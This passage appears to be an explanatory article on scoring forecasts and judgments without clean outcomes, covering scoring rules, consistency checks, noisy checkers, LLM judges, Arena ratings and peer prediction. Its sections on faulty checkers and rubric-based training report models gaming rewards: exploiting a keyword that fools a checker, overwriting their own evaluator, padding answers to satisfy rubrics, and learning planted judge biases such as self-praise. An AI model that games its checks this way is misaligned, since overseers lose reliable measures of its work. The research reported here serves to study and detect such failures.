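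If the city wants honest forecasts for both policies, it generally has to choose between them with some randomness. If two forecasters disagree only about a policy that the city will certainly reject, any given report has the same expected score for both of them. The same report is therefore best for both, and it can't be honest for both.

The drawback is that the city sometimes adopts a policy it expects to fail, which lowers its chance of success from 60% to 55%. If it adopts B, the worse policy, only 1% of the time, its chance of success is 59.5%, but it then has to multiply the penalty by 100 whenever it adopts B. Chen and colleagues prove that the most a decision maker might have to pay grows without limit as an option's chance of being chosen approaches zero. Forecasters may also doubt that the city would carry out a bad policy. A doctor could hardly give a patient the treatment they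 expect to be worse just to keep a forecaster honest.

A city that only needs to know which policy is best can avoid the randomness by paying for a recommendation. A company choosing between solar and wind power, for example, could offer one expert a small share of the profit. Chen and colleagues show that a suitable score can also elicit the expert's estimate of how likely the recommended option is to succeed. Suppose the expert recommends a policy, gives a probability *q* that it will succeed, and receives 2*q* − *q*² if it does and −*q*² if it doesn't. Damani and colleagues used the same reward to train a model to state its confidence. An expert who believes a policy will succeed with probability *p* and says so expects to earn *p*², which is 0.36 for policy A and 0.01 for policy B, so the expert recommends A and says 60%. The city still learns nothing reliable about B, and the method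 works only with a single expert.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes using two or more forecasters and rewarding each for being more accurate than the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards an easily predicted option, because the others can predict it just as easily. The paper proves that a decision maker can get honest forecasts this way and still always take the best option, and it reports supporting experiments in a toy environment. However, the argument seems to hold only if the forecasters know roughly the same things. The expert in the hiring example was also paid for beating someone else's forecast, but gained by steering because they knew more about one of the developers.

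### Forecasts that change the outcome

If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, its readers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use an example in which publishing a probability *q* of a bank run makes the actual probability

*f*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9)

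A forecast is honest here if it matches the chance of a run after people have read it, so that *f*(*q*) = *q*. Three forecasts meet this condition (10%, 60% and 90%), and each is self-fulfilling. The table gives the expected Brier penalty, calculated from the formula, for these and two other forecasts.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
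| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Announcing that a run is certain gets the best expected score. That forecast is less accurate than any of the honest ones, but it makes a run so likely that the outcome is easy to predict. The Brier score also gives no reason to prefer an honest forecast of 10%, under which the bank will probably survive, to an honest forecast of 90%.

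Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score. For each one, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast where some other forecast scores better. The penalty for a small misreport grows with the square of its size, while its effect on how predictable the event is grows in direct proportion to its size. If the misreport is small enough, the gain from making the event more predictable can therefore exceed the penalty, so a forecaster with any influence on the event can nearly always gain from a slight misreport.

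Even when a forecast only weakly influences the event, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the actual probability. Suppose that raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the chance of the event by one point. Under the Brier score, a forecaster can then do best by saying 0% when the actual chance is 5%. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated influence, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10. These are toy models, so they don't show how large the errors would be for real forecasts.

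For yes/no events, some proper scores can bring the best forecast as close as desired to an honest one, if the evaluator knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. But the stakes under these scores vary enormously. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% but only a few cents for accuracy near 50%, and a model trained this way might forecast badly where the stakes are low. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can remove the error completely.

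Another approach is to change what the forecaster optimizes. The evaluator publishes a forecast, observes how often the event follows, and adjusts the next forecast towards that frequency, treating it as fixed. In the bank example, a forecast of 30% leads to a 24.6% chance of a run, so the next forecast is 24.6%, and later forecasts settle at 10%. If the first forecast is 75%, they settle at 90%. In both cases the final forecast matches the chance of a run that it produces, but the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

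An evaluator can also prevent forecasts from influencing the outcomes they are scored against by asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. They could seal a random share of the forecasts until the outcome is known and score only those. The forecaster then has the usual incentive to be honest, but the published forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them.

### Outcomes that are far off or rare

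A forecast about 2040 can't be scored in time to help anyone choose between two AI systems today. Rare events cause a similar delay, because it takes hundreds of similar questions to tell whether 1% or 0.1% was the better forecast. Even if an event has a 1% chance on each of 300 independent occasions, there is about a 5% chance that it never happens.

One way to score such forecasts sooner is to use an early proxy. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 30% chance that a new company will still be trading in ten years. Two years later, the evaluator asks analysts who have seen the company's accounts for their own estimate, *x*, and charges the forecaster (*q* − *x*)². If *x* equals the true probability *p* on average, the expected penalty is

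(*q* − *p*)² + the variance of *x*

The forecaster can't affect the second term, so honesty is still best. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) describes earlier work that extends this idea to other proper scores.

The proxy can be less noisy than the outcome. If the true probability is 30% and the analysts are equally likely to say 20% or 40%, the proxy's variance is 0.01, while the outcome's is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. But if the analysts are too optimistic and say 40% on average, the forecaster gets the best score by saying 40% too. The evaluator can detect such a bias only by comparing the proxy with outcomes in similar cases that have already resolved.

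*Consistency checks* need no outcome because they test whether a forecaster's answers to related questions fit together. If a model gives a bill a 50% chance of passing its first vote, and a 40% chance of becoming law if it does, it should give a 20% chance that both happen. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten such checks and measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

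Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. A trader treats these as market prices and is rewarded by the logarithmic score for improving them. Moving them to about 45% and 55% earns the trader roughly 0.01 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count an inconsistency of at least this size as a failed check. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half of checks of this kind.

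For any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set gets a better proper score whatever happens, a result that *Probability Contracts* (2026) traces to a 2009 paper by Predd and colleagues. This is a mathematical reason to expect inconsistency to reduce accuracy. In this example, the two original forecasts have a total Brier penalty of 0.61 if the event happens and 0.41 if it doesn't. Changing them to 45% and 55%, which are consistent, lowers the penalty by only 0.005 in either case, to 0.605 or 0.405.

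Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent models also forecast more accurately. They used eight language models, with and without written reasoning, and two sets of questions that had already resolved. One set came from forecasting sites, and a language model generated the other from news articles. The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

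| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional probability, as with the bill | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chance that two events both happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question in different words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did well on both sets, but some of the others were poor indicators of accuracy. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models do better in general. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test unrelated to forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, only slightly weaker than those of the combined checks. The comparison also included few forecasters, all from 2024 or earlier.

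Consistency shouldn't be rewarded by itself, because a model that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording even though its answers carry no information. Paleka and colleagues also tried correcting a model's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting the answers to fit together. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

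The reverse seems to work better. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster8B mainly on real outcomes, without rewarding consistency directly, and most kinds of consistency improved. On questions that resolve by 2028, its violations fell by 15% on the trading measure. Violations of the check on two events both happening fell by 75%, but the model became less consistent about an event and its opposite.

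Later papers disagree about how well these checks can still distinguish between models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled simple logical relationships reliably, such as outcomes that can't both happen. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) checked groups of stock-market forecasts together and found that models differed more in consistency than in accuracy. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Harder checks may therefore remain useful after models can pass the easy ones. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalizing inconsistency during training, but the failed attempt to improve accuracy by correcting forecasts is a reason to test accuracy separately.

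### When the record is wrong

An outcome may arrive on time but be recorded incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues used an AI search tool to resolve their news questions and found an error rate of just under 5%. An evaluator can estimate such error rates by checking a random sample by hand.

Suppose the system records "yes" for 10% of events that didn't happen, and "no" for 20% of events that did. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a recorded "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. Under an ordinary Brier score, they would do best by reporting this 59% chance of a recorded "yes" instead of the 70% chance they give the event itself.

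A *surrogate scoring rule* corrects for this. Let *a* be the false-positive rate, *b* the false-negative rate, and *S*(*q*, 1) and *S*(*q*, 0) the ordinary scores for a report *q* when the event does and doesn't happen. The evaluator needs new scores, *R*₁ for a recorded "yes" and *R*₀ for a recorded "no", that give the right average in both cases:

(1 − *b*)*R*₁ + *bR*₀ = *S*(*q*, 1)

*aR*₁ + (1 − *a*)*R*₀ = *S*(*q*, 0)

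Multiplying the first equation by 1 − *a* and the second by *b*, then subtracting, removes *R*₀ and gives

*R*₁ = ((1 − *a*)*S*(*q*, 1) − *bS*(*q*, 0)) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

The same method gives

*R*₀ = ((1 − *b*)*S*(*q*, 0) − *aS*(*q*, 1)) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

A report of 70% ordinarily has a Brier penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Suppose 20% of events that happen are recorded as "no" and 10% of those that don't are recorded as "yes". The adjusted penalty for a recorded "yes" is (0.9 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.7 = −0.024, a small bonus, and the adjusted penalty for a recorded "no" is 0.547. If the event happened, the average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547 = 0.09. If it didn't, the average is 0.1 × (−0.024) + 0.9 × 0.547 = 0.49. These averages match the original penalties, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% does best by reporting 70%.

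However, individual scores become noisier. Liu and colleagues derive the variance, which has (1 − *a* − *b*)² in its denominator. The table applies their formula to an honest forecast of 70%.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Variance of the score | Forecasts needed for equal precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0.034 | 1 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.079 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.244 | 7.3 |
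| 45% | 45% | 3.99 | 119 |

If a record's false positive and false negative rates add up to 100%, no correction is possible, because the record is then independent of the truth, like a coin toss (Liu and Chen, 2018, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*).

The correction also requires that, given the true outcome, the record's errors are independent of what the forecaster knows. If the same misleading news article influences both the forecaster and the system that resolves the question, the average score may be wrong. The evaluator also needs accurate error rates. Later methods are designed to estimate these rates from other people's answers, but they require further assumptions.

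The formula can't help if the question is ambiguous, because there is no agreed fact to compare the record with. An evaluator can write a more precise rule next time, or annul the question, as Metaculus sometimes does. When reference datasets disagree, as they do for record temperatures, scoring forecasts against each one at least shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of dataset.

### Faulty checkers in training

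Developers face the same problem when an automatic checker supplies the rewards for training a model. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key gives "1/2", and software tests may accept a program with a bug they don't cover. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. On one set of maths problems, a checker based on fixed rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

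Suppose an answer earns 1 point whenever the checker accepts it. A right answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong answer earns *a*, a difference of 1 − *a* − *b*. This difference, which also appears in the surrogate score, is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. Reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts with one another, so random errors of these sizes should weaken the training signal without reversing it.

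Experiments broadly support this. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduced the advantage of being right to 0.20. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the maths test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the simple formula doesn't predict how every model will respond.

Errors that a model can learn to cause are much more dangerous. In an experiment with arithmetic problems, researchers made the checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". The trained model's success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A false-positive rate measured before training would have given little warning, because the model rarely used the word at first. The rate rose as training rewarded the model for using the word more often. In another study, a model that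 could overwrite its own evaluator ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

Corrections based on known error rates have limited use in training. One method estimates the false-negative rate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second checker. It raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when a checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format, but it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. When the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, the correction failed even when it used the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of these corrections against errors that a model can exploit.

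The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. One Qwen model gained 21.4 percentage points on a maths test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but the result shows that improvement during training doesn't prove that the checker was any good.

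Fixing the source of the errors usually seems better than correcting the rewards afterwards. In one set of programming tasks, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected reward for wrong code. Adding checks by a trusted checker during training can also help, but they may have to be frequent. In the arithmetic experiments, a trusted check every ten training steps was enough when the faulty checker had only stalled the model's progress, but preventing a complete collapse took one every two steps. Even then, the model kept producing the words that fooled the faulty checker.

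## What happens when a judge's opinion replaces the missing outcome?

An evaluator who has the right answers to some questions can use them to measure how often a checker is wrong. Nobody has a right answer to compare with a model's review of a paper, so the review's score has to come from a judge's opinion of it. Evaluators usually turn opinions into numbers by having people choose the better of two answers, asking a language model for a grade, or scoring the text against a list of weighted criteria.

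### Votes between two answers

The best-known votes come from Arena, a public website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that one of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability

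1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain that a logistic regression finds the model strengths that best fit the recorded votes. Leaderboards usually report these strengths on the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and B beats C in 75 of 100. A's odds against B are 1.5, so A leads by 400 × log₁₀ 1.5 = 70 points. B's odds against C are 3, which gives a lead of 191 points. A should therefore be 261 points ahead of C and win about 82% of the votes between them, even though no voter has compared the two.

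If A and C then meet and A wins only 70 votes out of 100, no set of ratings fits all three results. The best-fitting ratings put A 37 points above B, and B 150 points above C. They predict that A beats B 55% of the time, when it actually won 60%, and they are also off by about five percentage points for the other two pairs.

Luck also affects ratings. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the 95% confidence interval for its rating is still about 22 points either way.

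### Grades and rubrics

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that US doctors had asked at work. The same eight models then judged all the answers without seeing which model wrote them. Each judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, then ranked the eight answers. The average totals ranged from 16.41 out of 25 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 23.11 for Claude Opus 5. Doctors hadn't finished their own blind review, so it isn't yet known whether they would agree with the models' judgments.

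A *rubric* splits the grade into yes/no criteria, each with a weight. Some criteria describe faults, and the text earns their weight by avoiding them:

score = (weight of good criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

A rubric for the paper review might give 5 points for pointing out that the sample is too small, 2 for a clear recommendation, 2 for suggesting a better test and 3 for not inventing a problem. A review that points out the small sample and makes a clear recommendation, but suggests no test and invents a problem, scores 7/12, or 0.58. HealthBench, a widely used benchmark for medical chatbots, works similarly, with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by doctors.

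LLM judges agree fairly well with experts on such criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. Other studies report similar agreement between human graders.

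On a different set of answers, each of these models agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the models share some mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites stronger evidence of shared mistakes. When one specialized judging model was most confident and wrong, about 96% of the verdicts from LLM judges matched its wrong answer.

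### What changes a judge's mind

All these scores measure how a judge responds to a text. If the aim is to please voters, their response is the ground truth, just as laughter can be for a joke. But a voter who prefers one medical answer to another usually can't tell whether the recommended dose is safe, so a feature that makes an answer more appealing can raise its score without making it better.

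Answer length has a large effect on votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added style features to Arena's regression. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, while headings, lists and bold type each had one of 0.029 or less. Very enthusiastic answers also beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Li and colleagues had earlier corrected for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models. Such corrections can go too far, though, because a longer answer may win votes by being more useful.

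LLM judges also favour longer answers. Ansari and colleagues found that, among answers to the same question, one twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight on average, after controlling for which model wrote it. They also describe an experiment in which some judges gave long answers high scores even when researchers had paired them with unrelated questions, where the extra length couldn't have made the answers more useful.

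The order of the answers affects LLM judges less than it used to. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), this bias has almost disappeared from the latest LLM judges, but all five it tested still favoured longer answers.

Evaluators can check whether the order of two answers affects a judge's verdict by swapping them and asking again. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that stayed the same after the swap matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of pairs, depending on the judge, so even consistent verdicts were wrong about a third of the time. Verdicts that changed matched it on 47% to 51% of pairs, which is about chance.

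Even without a swap, a judge may give different verdicts on the same pair. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found this with the judges' random sampling turned off. The same model still won overall in all ten repeats, so this noise matters more for a single verdict than for an average over many.

People have similar biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment that turned some ordinary chats into votes between two models. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. In May 2026 Arena added a correction for each bias. Corrections like these work for biases that somebody has noticed and can measure.

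### Judges that favour their own writing

A model may rank its own answers highly because they are good. To separate this from bias, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest difference, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so the judges are probably responding to familiar style or content rather than to the name.

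Judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contained commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if it was their own. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On HealthBench, this bias shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points, though Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers there.

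Part of the self-preference found in earlier studies came from judges that couldn't tell which answer was better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model. On one set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own worse answer 39% of the time, only 7 percentage points more often than it favoured the replacement. About half of the earlier results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

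Uncertainty can't explain all of the newer medical results. A judge that guesses will tend to rank its own answers near the middle. This could account for the small effect in the two Qwen models, whose answers usually ranked near the bottom. The other judges, however, ranked GPT-5.6 Terra's answers above the middle, at about 3.7. Guessing would have moved them down, but Terra ranked them higher, at about 1.4.

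The usual remedy for self-preference is a panel of judges from different companies. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced this bias but did not eliminate it, and that the vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges.

### The dispute over Arena's leaderboard

Companies can also improve a rating by choosing which model's score to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish a score only for the one they released. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before launching Llama 4.

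The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if the models are identical. Singh and colleagues entered the same small model on a leaderboard twice, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the two identical entries overlapped, so the difference was noise. It also rejected a simulation in which private testing raised scores by about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how much the simulated models varied. LMArena estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived.

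That estimate is plausible if luck is the only cause. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high on average. But private versions aren't usually identical. If the real appeal of 27 versions to voters varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best will be about 30 points above average, and new votes won't remove that lead.

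LMArena regards this as a benefit because the leaderboard helps companies find their best models. That is true only if the versions voters like most are also the most useful, and Llama 4 gave reason to doubt that they are. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customized for human preference. He also criticized LMArena's first reply for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of versions and hide the weaker scores.

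Arena has since done more about lucky scores than about companies picking the best of several versions. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release. Its April 2026 policy still lets companies test several versions privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

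They also found that training a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, Arena-Hard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond.

### When the checker gives credit too easily

Training a model on a judge's scores is much more likely to exploit the judge's weaknesses than choosing among 27 finished versions is. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. One language model, the training checker, decided which criteria an answer met, and the weighted total of those criteria was the reward.

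The study compared two checkers, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose verdicts were not used in training, applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between a checker's score and the panel's came from the graders.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the checker had just started giving credit for. They measured the share of that credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

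| Training checker | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit rejected by the whole panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker checker, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, most of the new credit was for things the answers hadn't done, according to the panel. This was hard to predict from the checker's error rate before training, since GPT-4o-mini had wrongly given credit in only 10.3% of its verdicts on medical answers from the untrained model. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, learned to exploit the same checker at a similar rate.

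The mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, a criterion had several parts and the checker accepted an answer that met only some of them, such as one that named a drug's side effects but didn't say when to call a doctor. In the second, the checker inferred a point that the answer never stated. In the third, it accepted something that was only on the same general topic as the criterion. The stronger checker made the same kinds of mistakes about one seventh as often.

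HealthBench scores, graded by another model, supported the panel's verdict. When the medical model was trained with the weaker checker, its score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but with the stronger checker it kept nearly all of its improvement.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A checker can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel judges to compare the medical model trained with the stronger checker against the original model. The judges favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but favoured the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

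On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

This likely happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. If a rubric gives points for naming possible causes of a headache, a model can list fifteen and earn points for the right ones while losing few or no points for the wrong ones. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of the "include this" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault-avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The medical answers became almost three times as long and contained more false claims.

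A stronger checker reduced the harm. The judges' overall rating of the medical answers fell by 2.26 points after training with the weaker checker and by 0.95 with the stronger one. For science, the rating fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. But even the best of these four models beat its original version in only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

These comparisons also depend on opinion. When judging without a rubric, the judge was told to score conciseness separately and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a smaller gap. The study also included only one training run for each combination of settings, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. Still, a fall in factual correctness is a serious problem in medical answers, even if readers like the detail.

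The improvement on HealthBench doesn't contradict this result. HealthBench is also a rubric, and about 76% of its weight is for including things, so it can miss some of the same faults.

### Planting a bias on purpose

Ordinary judges have many biases, and nobody can observe the true quality of the answers, so it is hard to tell which bias a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one known bias at a time. One judge graded each answer against a rubric. A second judge looked for a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a blessing, or praise for the answer itself, and added a bonus of 0.5 when it found it.

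They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and separately on medical ones. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of four biases and two sets of tasks. The bonus then kept the total reward rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The table shows test scores for the models trained on each set of tasks.

| Training | Instruction-following test | HealthBench |
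| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The bonus for self-praise left the model worse than it was before training. On the instruction-following tasks, Arena-Hard would not have shown this decline, because the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained on the rubric alone scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's LLM judge rewards some of the same habits.

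The model began exploiting a bias as early as step 68 in one combination and as late as step 478 in another. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. In those cases, training on the rubric made the feature more frequent before the model learned to use it as a shortcut. This pattern is tentative because there were only six cases. If it holds, length would be an especially easy bias to exploit, since good answers are often longer than bad ones.

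### Where a judge is good enough

LLM judges are useful largely because they can grade many answers quickly. Ansari and colleagues collected 13,760 judgments from them before doctors had finished reviewing the answers. A rubric also makes the standard explicit, so a doctor can object to a particular criterion or add a missing one. Because the criteria were written down, Mahmoud and colleagues could find the imbalance in their rubrics, which a single overall grade would have hidden.

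Judges seem most dependable for finding large differences between models that weren't trained on the judges' scores. When Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric, the judges picked the same best answer as before 87.1% of the time and agreed with their earlier ranking on 91.5% of pairs, but they reproduced the order of all eight answers only 16.1% of the time. These results are a good reason to trust a wide gap more than a narrow one, although they measure consistency and don't show that doctors would choose the same answers.

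Even a weak judge can help a model improve early in training. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved on HealthBench for the first 200 steps, and the difficulty was knowing when to stop. A separate panel can detect that point, but using three leading models at every check is expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require the panel's scores. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose while training was helping and levelled off or fell when the panel's score did. In the medical runs with the weaker checker, stopping when the likelihood peaked gave a panel score within 0.13% of the best. The signal can't reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out, because it measures only how well the model has learned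 to write the answers the rubric asks for.

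## How can honest answers be rewarded when no outcome will ever be seen?

Human judges need a reason to be careful too. If a conference pays its reviewers the same whatever they write, a reviewer can skim a paper and recommend rejection. No outcome will ever show whether the recommendation was right, but the organizers can compare it with other reviews of the same paper.

The simplest way to use that comparison is to reward people when their answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game that did this. Two players saw the same image and scored if they typed the same label, which gave researchers a cheap supply of labelled images. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment schemes and shows that this one can discourage players from giving the most precise answer they know. For example, a player who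 recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture, but doubts that their partner will, does better to type "lynx".

People with an unusual experience have the same problem. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which half of all products are good and half bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience concludes that there is a 79% chance the product is bad, but still expects the next buyer to have a good experience with probability 0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 ≈ 0.54. If a website pays reviewers for agreeing with each other, this buyer should claim to be satisfied. Every other dissatisfied buyer should do the same, so the reviews would contain no information.

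### Turning a rating into a forecast

Miller and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2005 called *peer prediction*. A rater still gives only a rating. The evaluator works out what that rating implies about another rater's answer, then uses a proper scoring rule to score this implied forecast against the other rater's actual answer, which takes the place of the outcome.

Suppose an item is equally likely to be good or bad. A rater sees "high" quality with probability 0.8 if the item is good and 0.3 if it is bad, so 55% of all impressions are "high". A rater who sees "high" believes the item is good with probability 0.4/0.55 = 0.727, and expects a peer to see "high" with probability 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664. For a rater who sees "low", the same calculation gives a 0.411 probability that a peer sees "high".

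The evaluator treats the rater's answer as a forecast that the peer will say "high", with a probability of 66.4% if the rater answers "high" and 41.1% if the rater answers "low". The table shows the rater's expected Brier penalty if the peer is honest.

| What the rater saw | Penalty for saying "high" | Penalty for saying "low" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 0.223 | 0.287 |
| Low | 0.306 | 0.242 |

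Honest reports get the lower penalty in both rows. Lying replaces the forecast the rater believes with one they don't, which adds (0.664 − 0.411)² = 0.064 to the penalty. This also solves the dissatisfied buyer's problem, because their honest report counts as a 54% forecast that the next buyer will be satisfied, which is what they believe.

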